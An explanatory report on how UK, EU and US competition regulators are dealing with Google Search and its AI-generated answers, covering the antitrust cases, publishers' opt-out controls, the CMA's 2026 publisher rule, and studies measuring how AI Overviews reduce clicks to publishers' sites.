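# How the UK, the EU and the US Are Regulating Google Search and Its AI-Generated Answers

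## How AI answers use publishers' pages, and the laws that apply

Google Search is the search engine most people use, and for many websites it is the main way strangers find them. It handles about 90% of general searches in the UK, according to *The UK digital markets regime in action* by the law firm Kennedys. Since 2024 Google has also answered many searches itself. An AI Overview is an AI-generated summary shown above or among the ordinary results. AI Mode is a conversational search page where an AI-written answer replaces the list of links. Both use other people's web pages to produce their answers.

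Publishers complain that AI answers take readers who would once have clicked through to their sites, and that a site cannot keep its pages out of these answers without leaving the search engine it depends on. UK regulators use "publisher" to mean anyone who puts content on the open web, including shops and hobby sites.

That complaint comes amid wider proceedings over Google's power in search. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google in October 2025 as a firm with entrenched power in search, and in June 2026 it imposed a rule on how Google's AI may use publishers' pages. The European Commission, which enforces competition law for the EU, is pursuing Google under two laws. In the US, the Justice Department persuaded a federal court in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and the parties are now disputing the remedies on appeal.

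### How a page reaches the search results

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about a hosepipe ban, covering the start date, exemptions and fines. The web has no central register of pages, so Google's software has to find the article. Google's guide for website owners divides the search process into crawling, indexing and serving.

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages, and Google Search's crawler is called Googlebot. It will probably find the article through a link on the newspaper's front page or a list of new pages that the newspaper submits. Googlebot downloads the text and images and opens the page in a recent version of the Chrome browser, because many sites load their text with scripts that run only in a browser. It cannot access pages behind a login.

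According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the January consultation paper that set out the regulator's case for a rule, Google's systems then work out what the article is about and store the result in an index of hundreds of billions of pages. If forty newspapers run the same agency story, Google groups the copies and picks one to represent them, so a given newspaper's copy may well not be the one it picks.

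When somebody types "hosepipe ban", Google searches its index and ranks the matches using hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location and language. It does not accept payment for a higher rank. A publisher's article may appear near the top as a headline with a link and a snippet, a few lines of text that help the searcher decide whether to click.

### How the same page feeds an AI answer

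By now Google holds a copy of the article, and it can put that copy to other work.

Training is the use of publishers' pages furthest removed from readers. It uses text to adjust an AI model's internal numbers, and what the model learns stays in the model. Google trains its Gemini models this way, and whatever a model learns from the hosepipe article remains only as a faint statistical trace with no link back to the newspaper. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular job. The models that write AI Overviews are derived from Gemini, and Google may fine-tune them on pages that Googlebot has collected.

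Grounding happens when somebody asks a question. Google fetches relevant pages and has the model write its answer from them. Google tells site owners in its current advice that its ordinary ranking systems fetch these pages from the same index that supplies the links. It also describes "query fan-out", in which the model runs several related searches of its own. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Asking whether new turf may be watered during the ban could likewise lead to searches on the start date, the exemptions and the fines, any of which might return the newspaper's article. The model then writes a few sentences, and Google attaches links to supporting pages.

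AI answers tend to stay close to the wording of their sources. Google told the CMA that it trains the models to follow closely the snippets and links that a search returns. It also said that if a publisher could refuse grounding, its page would drop out of accurate, up-to-date, cited answers.

How much a publisher stands to lose depends on how its pages are used. Google argued to the CMA that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what to display, and so creates no substitute for a visit to the publisher's site. It added that a model relying on training alone would be static, often outdated and prone to making things up. This argument is fairly persuasive for news, since a model trained in March has no information about a ban announced in June. It is weaker for pages that go out of date slowly. A model can explain how to prune roses without fetching a page, and it may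 have learned this partly from a gardening site's text.

In June the CMA issued its final decision under the same title as the consultation paper. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records publishers' argument that if they could block only grounding, Google could rely on fine-tuning instead. Google said that the fine-tuned models also help Search interpret queries and rank ordinary results. If so, search and AI are hard to separate inside Google's systems, even if they look distinct on the screen.

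### The old exchange and the new bind

For most of Google's history, publishers let Googlebot copy their pages without charge, and Google sent them visitors. Few publishers signed an agreement. Corint Media, a German body that manages rights for media companies, and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web told the CMA that publishers had consented to this copying only so that Google could show their pages in search results and link to them.

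The CMA examined data from 13 news and press publishers and found that Google Search and Google's Discover feed of suggested articles together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. Google disputes the method behind that figure. One publisher projected internally that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscription revenue.

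A reader who only wanted the start date of the ban can now get it from the AI answer without opening the newspaper's article, and publishers report falling visits. The newspaper would like to keep its link in Google's results but refuse the summary. It cannot do this by blocking a crawler, because Googlebot collects pages for both, and a newspaper that blocks Googlebot loses its place in Google Search. It can block the crawlers of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, without affecting its place in Google's results.

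The European Publishers Council, a trade body, told the CMA that blocking Googlebot is "not commercially viable for most publishers". The CMA agreed that they have no realistic option but to allow it. It also concluded that Google can gather material for AI answers on terms its competitors cannot match, since none of them can offer a place in Google's results in return. Publishers have little power to bargain for payment, because blocking Googlebot would hurt them far more than it would hurt Google.

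Google does not accept that there are two separate uses. It says AI answers continue earlier features such as the boxed extracts known as featured snippets, and its *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* warns against new controls that leave searchers with a "fragmented or confusing experience". Google also says that people who click through from pages with AI Overviews tend to stay longer on the site they visit. Much of the argument with regulators is about whether an AI answer is the next version of the snippet or a rival to the page itself. The hosepipe example suggests it can be either, depending on whether the reader wanted one fact or the whole article.

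### What publishers could refuse before June 2026

Site owners did have controls, the oldest of which is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website in which the owner states which crawlers may fetch which parts. AI is "integral to how Search functions", according to Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, so owners managed Search's access to a site by writing instructions for Googlebot in that file. A newspaper that barred Googlebot kept its text out of AI answers but also lost its ordinary results. The noindex tag, a line in a page's code, had much the same effect for a single page, removing it from both the links and the AI answers.

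The nosnippet tag came closer to what publishers wanted. A page with this tag still appeared in the results as a link, without descriptive text, and Google told the CMA that it would not use such a page to create AI Overviews. Variants of the tag let a site owner limit the snippet's length or exclude one passage from it. But a publisher that used nosnippet had to compete for clicks with only a headline. In a 2019 blog post calling for changes to the EU's copyright directive, Google reported research in which cutting the detail shown to roughly this level reduced traffic to publishers by 45%. The research predates AI answers, so the loss today could be larger or smaller. The CMA also thought the tag was likely to affect a page's ranking.

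Tags that editors added after publication also took effect too late for most news, which loses its value within days. They applied only when Googlebot next visited the page, and Google warns that this can take anywhere from several days to several months.

In 2023 Google added Google-Extended, which lets a site withhold its pages from AI uses outside Google Search. Google-Extended is a name that a site owner can write into robots.txt. It is not a crawler, although the trade press described it as one, as in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI*. Google says its existing crawlers still fetch the pages, but the entry restricts what Google may do with them. The restriction applies to training future Gemini models, and to grounding in the Gemini assistant (called Bard in 2023) and in Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers.

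Google told the UK Parliament that publishers could use Google-Extended without affecting their inclusion or ranking in Search. But AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Search, so the control did not apply to them. A newspaper could keep its hosepipe article out of the Gemini assistant's answers and still find it summarised at the top of a results page. Nor did the control stop Google from fine-tuning the models inside Search on the article. Several publishers told the CMA that they could not tell which other products Google-Extended covered. The confusion seems to have lasted, since on 24 November 2026 Google added a standalone page to explain the control.

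So the newspaper could not keep its link and snippet while refusing to let Google ground AI answers in its pages, and it could refuse fine-tuning inside Search only by withdrawing from Search. It also could not easily measure how AI answers affected it, because Google combined clicks from AI answers with all other search clicks in its reports to site owners. Google's terms of service forbade the automated checking that might have provided the missing data. In June 2026 Google began testing an opt-out for AI answers, which it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

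### The legal tools

All the cases against Google over search rest on competition law or on newer statutes that grew out of it. Four provisions matter most.

| Law | Who decides | Must anyone prove wrongdoing first? | Possible orders | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 102 of the EU Treaty | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | Yes: a dominant position and an abuse of it | End the conduct; change business practices; in rare cases, sell part of the business | 10% of worldwide annual turnover |
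| EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | No: duties follow from designation as a gatekeeper. A fine requires a finding of breach | Specific steps to meet a duty; for systematic breaches, a sale of part of the business | 10% of worldwide turnover; 20% for repeat breaches |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | CMA, subject to the Competition Appeal Tribunal | No: rules follow from designation with strategic market status. A fine requires a breach | Conduct requirements; wider interventions, including a sale of part of the business | 10% of worldwide turnover |
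| Section 2 of the US Sherman Act | Federal courts, in suits by the Justice Department, states or private parties | Yes: monopoly power and unlawful conduct to gain or keep it | Injunctions, up to a break-up | No fine in civil suits; private plaintiffs can win triple damages. In criminal cases, $100 million for a company |

None of these laws prohibits a firm from being large. Under Article 102 and the Sherman Act, a firm may lawfully hold a dominant position, and the authority has to show what the firm did to abuse or preserve it. Proving this takes years, and the market often changes in the meantime. Legislators passed the DMA and the UK Act largely because they found this process too slow. Under both, once the regulator has designated a firm, it can hold the firm to rules about future behaviour without showing that the firm did anything wrong.

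The DMA and the UK Act differ in how their rules are made. The DMA, adopted in 2022, gives every gatekeeper the same list of duties, and the Commission can issue a specification decision setting out what a firm must do to meet one of them. The list wasn't written with AI answers in mind, so the Commission has to fit a publisher's complaint to an existing duty or fall back on Article 102. The UK Act has no standard list. The CMA writes conduct requirements for one firm at a time, and each requirement has to serve a statutory objective (fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency), belong to a type that the Act permits, and be proportionate. The CMA based its publisher rule chiefly on a type that bars a designated firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its products alongside another, which in legal terms treats AI answers as something Google had bundled with search.

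The maximum fines are high. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a fine of 10% of that would be roughly $35 billion. American judges can't impose a comparable penalty in a civil monopoly case, so the terms of the injunction matter most there.

These competition rules are separate from copyright law. Copyright binds everyone who copies a work, while the competition rules apply to a firm because of its market power. Copyright also protects an article's wording but not its facts, so an AI answer that gives the start date of a hosepipe ban in its own words may lose the newspaper a reader without infringing anything. The CMA kept its publisher rule independent of the UK government's unfinished policy on AI and copyright. Google objected that the rule could place it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals", which is true, and follows from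 regulating market power. The two areas of law do overlap in one place. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers a right to refuse certain online uses of their work or to charge for them. Two respondents to the CMA's consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined this right, because a publisher that depends on Google can rarely refuse it.

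## Google search cases before AI answers, 2010 to 2024

When Google began putting AI answers above its search results in 2024, competition authorities had been pursuing it over search for fourteen years. By the end of that year, courts in both Europe and the US had ruled that Google dominated search and had used or protected that position illegally. Those cases concerned harm to price-comparison sites, competing search engines and advertisers. No authority had taken a case to judgment over Google's use of text from other people's pages.

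### Shopping: how favouring one's own service became an abuse

The first case concerned comparison shopping services, which list many online shops' offers for the same product and depend on a steady flow of visitors. Google entered this business in Europe in 2004 with Froogle, later renamed Google Shopping. *Antitrust* (2017), the European Commission's press release announcing its decision, quotes an internal Google document from 2006: "Froogle simply doesn't work".

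In January 2008 Google began to change how its price-comparison service appeared in search results, starting with Germany and the UK. A search for a kettle might bring up a box of results from that service, later with pictures, at or near the top of the page. Rival services could appear only as plain blue links, which Google's ranking algorithms tended to push down. One of these algorithms, Panda, demoted sites with little original content, such as price-comparison sites, which consist largely of shops' listings. Google exempted its own box from these demotions. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on page four.

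The Commission objected that Google applied one set of criteria to its rivals and another to itself, which lawyers call self-preferencing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), the Commission did not object to Google's criteria for relevance or to its promoting shopping results that it thought useful. Neither practice was unlawful on its own. To prove an abuse of dominance, the Commission also had to show that the unequal treatment could damage competition.

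In its 2017 Google Shopping decision, the European Commission found that Google had held more than 90% of general search in most European countries since 2008, and that few people used a second search engine. The ten results on the first page took about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on page two took about 1%. Position affected clicks independently of relevance, since the top result lost about half its clicks when it was moved to third place.

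The European Commission next examined traffic. Visits to certain rivals had fallen suddenly, by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany, and the Commission could find no other explanation. Traffic to Google's service in the UK rose 45-fold, but the sudden falls are better evidence because a service that starts small can multiply its traffic for many reasons. The Commission also concluded that rivals could not replace the lost visitors through apps, social networks, other search engines or people who came to their sites directly. A service with fewer visitors attracts fewer shops, which makes it less useful and drives away more visitors. The Commission reasoned that rivals might close, leaving shoppers with less choice. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to position and display rival services by the same methods as its own.

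Google's main legal defence relied on a 1998 judgment about Oscar Bronner, an Austrian publisher who wanted a larger competitor's home-delivery network to carry his newspaper. The Court of Justice held that a dominant firm has to share such a facility only under strict conditions, including that the facility is indispensable to the firm asking for it. Google argued that the Commission was in effect demanding access to its shopping boxes without trying to show that those conditions were met. The judges rejected this argument because Google already admitted its rivals to the results page, and the complaint concerned how it treated them there.

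The General Court, the EU's lower court, had largely upheld the decision in 2021. It struck out the finding that the conduct also harmed competition among search engines, because the Commission's reasoning was too vague. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024. According to the court's press summary, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), a dominant firm does not generally break the law by treating its own products better than its competitors'. Google's conduct was unlawful because of the circumstances, chiefly that comparison sites depended heavily on its traffic and had little to replace it with. To apply Article 102 to any other Google service, the Commission would have to prove those circumstances again.

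The case lasted nearly fourteen years. Google replaced the original boxes with boxes of paid product ads in 2013, four years before the Commission reached its decision.

### Android and the gatekeeper rules

The second European case was about how people come to use Google Search. Phone makers that use Android, Google's operating system, generally want to offer Google's app store, the Play Store. Google licensed the store only to manufacturers that also installed Google Search and the Chrome browser. To install Search and the Play Store, manufacturers had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. Google also gave some manufacturers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no rival search engine on an agreed range of devices.

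In July 2018 the Commission treated all three restrictions as parts of a single strategy to protect Google's dominance in search, and fined the company €4.34 billion. In 2022 the General Court annulled the finding on the revenue-sharing deals and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal, ending the case. Google had argued that people used its apps because they preferred them. According to the court's press summary, *Google Android* (2026), the General Court was entitled to find a "status quo bias" towards pre-installed apps, and Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained what users did.

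That ruling should also help the Commission in later cases. The Commission does not always have to work out what would have happened without the conduct, or prove that the conduct could shut out a competitor as efficient as Google. Both exercises are largely guesswork for a firm of Google's size, because no equally efficient competitor exists.

By then the Commission could act more quickly under the DMA. In September 2023 it designated Alphabet a gatekeeper for eight services, including Google Search, and the duties applied from March 2024. One duty forbids gatekeepers to rank their own services more favourably than similar services from other firms. This makes the principle behind the Shopping case a standing rule, which the Commission can enforce without measuring lost clicks or predicting which rivals will close. In July 2026 it found that Google was still favouring its own services. Other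 duties require Google to share search data with competing search engines and to let Android users easily change their default search engine.

The DMA also requires Google to give businesses fair and non-discriminatory conditions of access to its search engine. This duty is the closest to publishers' concerns, but it covers access to Search and does not specify what Google may do with a page after copying it.

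### The American case: defaults, data and quality

The US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020 over default deals, the contracts under which Google pays browser and phone makers to preset its search engine. Judge Amit Mehta heard the evidence in Washington in autumn 2023, together with a related suit by a group of states led by Colorado, and ruled in August 2024.

A US monopoly case has to begin by defining a market. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) later summarised Mehta's ruling as finding that Google had maintained monopolies in two markets, general search services and general search text advertising, through exclusive distribution agreements.

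The first market consists of search engines that cover the whole web. Google argued for a broader market, since people also look for products on Amazon and for hotels on Expedia. Mehta accepted that they do, but found that users do not regard a shopping site as a replacement for a general search engine, which handles every kind of question. Google had about 89% of this market in the US in 2020, and about 95% on mobile phones. The second market consists of the text advertisements that look much like ordinary results. Mehta found that Google could raise the price of these without worrying about what rivals charged. He did not find that Google had a monopoly in search advertising as a whole, where Amazon and others sell a great deal.

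Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, according to Sandeep Vaheesan (2026) in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that filed briefs in support of the government. The disputed contracts covered the browsers and devices used for about half of all US search queries.

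Google argued that its critics were exaggerating the effect of defaults, which anyone can change in a few taps. Part of the evidence against this came from Microsoft's browser, Edge, where Bing is the preset search engine. Bing handled about 80% of searches on Edge, but only a small fraction elsewhere. Differences between Edge users and other people may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

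Google's better argument was that it had won the contracts because Apple and others had freely chosen the best search engine. Mehta agreed that Google's was the best, but he still found the deals unlawful because no rival had a realistic chance of outbidding Google. A browser maker that switched would give up an enormous, dependable payment from Google, and a smaller search engine would have to cover that loss while earning far less from each search.

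The deals also maintained Google's lead in quality. Google records what people type, which results they choose, and whether they come back and try another. It uses these records to rank later results, and they help most with rare questions, where a small search engine may have almost no history to learn from. Being the default therefore brings Google more searches, and the data from them improves its results. Better results attract more users and more advertising money, some of which pays for the next default. Google collected as much user data in thirteen months as Bing did in more than seventeen years. Google argued that additional data becomes less valuable as it accumulates. Mehta accepted this to a degree but found that scale still mattered a good deal.

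Generative AI came up at the trial mainly as a possible threat to Google. If a chatbot could answer questions without years of click data, Google's data advantage would matter less and a newcomer might be able to compete. Mehta found that AI could not yet replace the basic work of fetching, indexing and ranking pages, and that it had not materially reduced the need for user data. No witness told him that chatbots would threaten search engines in the near term. His findings were a fair reading of evidence gathered about a year after ChatGPT's release, but they soon became outdated, and he made new findings on generative AI when he ruled on remedies in September 2025.

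His finding matters to publishers in a way that nobody was arguing about at the time. If an AI system still needs a search engine's index to give good answers, it still needs the pages in that index.

### What the cases left out

These cases leave out AI answers partly because of timing. Lawyers finished presenting evidence in the American trial in November 2023, six months before Google launched AI Overviews in the US, and the European Commission had decided the Shopping and Android cases years earlier.

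The legal theories would not have fitted publishers easily in any case. An authority has to identify a market and show how competition in it suffered. Google competed with comparison sites for shoppers and with Bing for searches. Newspapers gave Google their pages for free and got readers for free, so there was no price to examine and no obvious market to define. The Shopping remedy would not have helped newspapers much, because it gives rivals equal treatment in the shopping box. A publisher that objects to AI answers wants its text kept out of them and its link left where it was in the search results.

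Two German associations of newspaper and magazine publishers joined the Shopping litigation on the Commission's side, but that case concerned comparison sites. In the US case, the group of states led by Colorado argued that Google had hidden specialised sites such as Yelp and Expedia too far down its results. Judge Mehta rejected that claim before the trial, in August 2023, because the states had not shown that the practice harmed competition in the markets they had defined.

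The advertising-technology cases are separate and concern the tools websites use to sell advertising space. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over these tools in September 2025. In the US, Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google liable in April 2025. In a ruling unsealed in September 2026, she ordered Google to connect its tools with competitors' and share data, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026), but declined to order a sale.

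Regulators had come across the copying problem by March 2013, when the Commission's preliminary concerns included Google's use of other sites' original content, such as customer reviews, in its own specialised search services without their consent. Google offered to let any site refuse this without unduly affecting its ranking in ordinary results. It had made a similar promise to the US Federal Trade Commission that January, after some sites complained that Google had threatened to remove them from search when they objected. The European offer was part of a larger settlement, which failed in September 2014 after comparison sites and other complainants attacked its terms for how results would be displayed. The Commission's formal charges in April 2015 covered only comparison shopping.

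## AI answers arrive: the evidence on publishers' traffic, 2024 to 2026

Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search for everyone in the US on 15 May 2024, eleven years after the European Commission first raised the issue of Google's use of other sites' text. The UK and Japan followed in August. Google began introducing the feature in EU countries in early 2025, by which time it was available in more than 100 countries, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). It did not reach France until 22 July 2026.

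Google opened AI Mode to all US users in May 2025 and to UK users that July. On 19 May 2026 it announced a further redesign of Search. The CMA noted that the redesign gave prominence to AI features and added more AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for the user. The main studies of clicks all use data from before the redesign.

AI summaries have also spread to more searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), a study of American adults' browsing, found them on 18% of Google searches in March 2025. Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) found them on about 42% of searches by the US desktop users in its sample in January and February 2026. The two groups of people differ, so the true rise may be smaller than these figures suggest.

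### Falling referrals, and more than one cause

Publishers' own visitor counts are the simplest evidence. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, surveyed premium publishers in mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the median publisher received 10% fewer visits from Google Search than a year earlier, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

A count like this shows that visits fell, but not why. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) uses estimates from the analytics firm Semrush to separate search-engine visits from direct visits, in which readers type a site's address or use a bookmark. Both fell after May 2024. AI Overviews cannot divert readers who never open Google, so something else was also reducing news readership. Total visits to news sites had already dropped to a lower level in early 2023, more than a year before AI Overviews launched.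 Google also revised its ranking algorithm in August 2024, and such a change can move a site down the results even without AI answers.

Some of the fall in direct visits may be a delayed effect of fewer visits from search, since people who never find a site through Google don't bookmark it. Even so, AI Overviews probably don't account for all of a publisher's loss.

The CMA's 37% figure for 13 news and press publishers, which Google disputes, measures how exposed they are to Google, not how much they have lost. About 28 points came from Search and 9 from the Discover feed. In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), Google also disagreed that recent changes to Search had harmed publishers, and complained that parts of the proposed rule would amount to regulation motivated by "unclear and unevidenced harms".

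### Searches with and without a summary

Researchers have to look at what people do on the results page to separate the effect of summaries from other influences on traffic. Pew collected 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app that tracked their browsing. Of these searches, 12,593 produced a summary.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, against 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

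Google publicly dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade publication PPC Land. Pew's method does have a weakness, because Pew did not see the pages its panel had seen. It ran each search again between 7 and 17 April, using a service that copies web pages, and recorded whether a summary appeared then. Google does not always show a summary for the same search, so Pew must have put some searches in the wrong group. But random errors like these would usually narrow the gap between the groups, so they are unlikely to explain it.

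The mix of searches is a more serious problem, because Google doesn't add summaries at random. In Pew's data they appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words, but on 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "when" or "why". Somebody who asks when the hosepipe ban starts might have read the date in an ordinary snippet without clicking anything, while somebody who types the name of the local newspaper will almost certainly click through to its site. Some of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates would therefore exist even if Google had never written a summary. Because of this selection bias, a raw comparison probably overstates the effect of the summaries.

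Marketing firms have instead tracked searches over time. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) compares results for 300,000 search terms before AI Overviews existed with results from two years later. The click rate for top-ranked pages was 58% lower when a summary appeared. Ahrefs had put the loss at 34.5% in April 2025, and publishers then used that figure in a complaint to the European Commission and the CMA. Seer Interactive looked at 42 client organisations and found that, for searches with a summary, the click rate on unpaid results fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025.

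Comparisons over time are hard to interpret because many other things changed in those two years. In Seer's data, clicks on paid advertisements fell by 68% on the same searches, more than clicks on unpaid results did. Yet Agarwal and Sen later found no change in advertising clicks when they removed the summaries. Their test included few advertising clicks, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one that large. Some of the fall that Seer measured probably had other causes.

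### Wikipedia as a natural experiment

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the staggered launch to make a cleaner comparison. Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of how many people reach each article from search engines, and many articles exist in several languages. About 40% of the traffic to English Wikipedia comes from the US, which had AI Overviews from May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries that did not get the feature by default during 2024.

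The two researchers matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 530,000 with their French ones, then compared how search visits changed between December 2023 and December 2024. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If a footballer's death sends readers to the same article in every language, the surge largely cancels out.

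English Wikipedia articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. The percentages are small partly because the data include unaffected readers. Most visitors to English Wikipedia live outside the US, and even in the US only some searches showed a summary. If American readers accounted for the entire fall, their search visits would have dropped by roughly 13%. The real American figure is probably somewhat lower, because other countries with many English-language readers got AI Overviews during the year.

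The method assumes that, without AI Overviews, visits to all three editions would have moved in step. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this in several ways and found no significant earlier trend that would explain the drop. They also tested how far the editions could have drifted apart for unrelated reasons before the result became doubtful. It held for a drift of up to 40% of the largest pre-launch change in the German comparison and up to 35% in the French one, so a fairly small unrelated drift could still cast doubt on it. For instance, if people had taken up ChatGPT faster in English than in German or French, the data would look much the same.

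Wikipedia is also an unusual publisher because it is among the sites that AI summaries cite most often, but those links did not make up for the visits it lost. Reddit, another heavily cited site, seems to have fared differently. Zhang and colleagues (2026), cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit ranks lower than Wikipedia in many ordinary results, so a link in a summary may give it prominence it lacked before.

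### Removing the summary at random

Agarwal and Sen addressed selection bias with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For the third, it sent every search to AI Mode.

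Because people were randomly assigned to see the summaries or not, the first two groups should have searched for similar things, and they did. Google produced a summary, or would have, on 43% of searches in one group and 41% in the other. More than 95% of people in each group noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure, so they had little reason to alter their behaviour.

On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search on outside websites, excluding advertisements, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension had deleted it. The summaries therefore reduced clicks by about 38%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups made almost the same number of clicks, 0.63 and 0.66. In July, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gave a revised figure of 39.8%. The revised analysis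 includes a second stage in which the researchers swapped the groups' treatment. People who began to see summaries clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more.

These numbers also allow an estimate of the selection bias. Among people who saw Google's normal page, searches with a summary averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a raw gap of about 40%. Removing the summary raised the average from 0.38 to 0.61. So the searches that Google chose for summaries would have led to only slightly fewer clicks anyway, and the summary itself caused nearly all of the gap.

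Pew's raw gap, a fall of 47%, may therefore be closer to the truth than Google's objection implies. But Google showed summaries on a narrower set of searches in early 2025, so selection may have mattered more then. Only the proportional falls are comparable between the two studies, because Pew looked at the next page a person visited, while Agarwal and Sen counted all the clicks a search produced.

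The loss came almost entirely from searches where the summary was at the top of the page, as more than 80% of summaries were. Without that summary, clicks on the first ordinary result nearly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.23 per search. Summaries further down had no measurable effect. But Google decides where each summary goes, so searches with lower summaries may differ in other ways, and the experiment can't prove that moving a summary down the page would restore the clicks.

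The effect was large for informational searches, in which people want to learn something. It was too small to detect when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy something, although the sample contained fewer of those searches.

The third group's results are weaker evidence. People in AI Mode made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, against 0.52 for people who used the normal page, counting all searches this time. But many of them removed the extension or found a way round it, and those who stayed were probably the ones who minded AI Mode least. The researchers also counted each conversation as a single search, however many questions it contained, which if anything would have raised the AI Mode figure.

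The experiment covered American desktop users who agreed to let researchers watch them browse for a few weeks. It can't show what happens on phones or how habits change over several years.

Google has also run its own randomised trial, which the CMA disclosed in its January 2026 consultation. The trial compared searches that showed an AI Overview with searches that would have triggered one but did not show it. Publishers' sites received fewer clicks when the summary appeared. The CMA blacked out the size of the fall and at least one limitation of the trial, so outsiders can't compare the result with the 38% fall that Agarwal and Sen found. But both trials used the strongest design available and both found fewer clicks, which makes it hard for Google to maintain that summaries leave clicks unaffected. The UK rule of June 2026 obliges Google to give publishers figures on how people engage with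 their content in AI answers.

### What this means for one site's traffic

A fall of 38% or 40% applies only to searches that show a summary, so the effect on a site's total traffic depends on how often its links appear on those results pages. Each appearance of a link on any results page is called an impression.

Suppose a gardening site gets 100 impressions in Google's results, each with a 15% chance of a click when there is no summary. The site gets 15 visits. If Google adds summaries to 30 of those results pages and the chance of a click on them falls to 8%, those 30 impressions bring 2.4 visits, while the other 70 still bring 10.5. Total visits fall by 14%, to 12.9.

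The click rates in this example come from Pew, and the 30% share is an assumption. The calculation also assumes that people search as often as before, that the site keeps its ranking, and that the summary causes the whole difference between 15% and 8%. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Visits per 100 impressions before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 impressions get a summary; clicks there fall from 15% to 8% | 15.0 | 12.9 | 14% |
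| The same, but those 30 searches would have had a click rate of only 12% anyway | 14.1 | 12.9 | 9% |
| 60 impressions get a summary; clicks there fall from 15% to 8% | 15.0 | 10.8 | 28% |

The second row is the selection problem in miniature. Treating Pew's gap as pure cause would overstate that site's loss by more than half.

The experiment measured the overall effect directly. Across all searches, people who saw summaries made 0.52 outside clicks per search and those who did not made 0.64, a fall of about 19%. Part of that difference comes from searches with no summary in either group, where the small gap was probably chance. Excluding that gap, the fall is nearer 16%.

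An average like this hides large differences between sites. Summaries appeared on 53% of informational searches, 15% of searches for a particular site and 6% of searches by people ready to buy, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. The gardening site is badly exposed, much more so than a newspaper is for visits from readers who type its name into Google.

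Search is also only one source of readers. A site that gets 28% of its visits from Google Search, as the CMA's news publishers did, loses about 4% of all its visits if its search clicks fall by 14%.

### Are the remaining clicks worth more?

Google has argued that publishers should consider the quality of visits as well as the number. Liz Reid, who heads Google Search, has said that AI Overviews bring "higher-quality clicks" and mostly eliminate "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and immediately leaves. If so, publishers lose visitors who wanted a single fact and keep those who read the whole article. This is plausible, but Google has not released data to support it.

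Agarwal and Sen tested Google's claim in the revised version of their paper. If summaries mostly prevent worthless visits, removing the summaries should bring those visits back and make the average click look worse. But clicks did not look worse without summaries. In both groups, about four in ten clicks ended with the person returning to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any further action. Time spent on the site did not differ measurably either, though it is a noisy measure. These results count against Google's claim about bounce clicks, but they don't cover purchases or subscriptions, so they don't rule out every version of the claim.

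Summaries might also make searching easier, so people search more and publishers recover some clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. People made about 98 searches each during the study, and the data are consistent with summaries having raised or lowered that number by a tenth. A rise that large would offset part of the loss, but not most of it.

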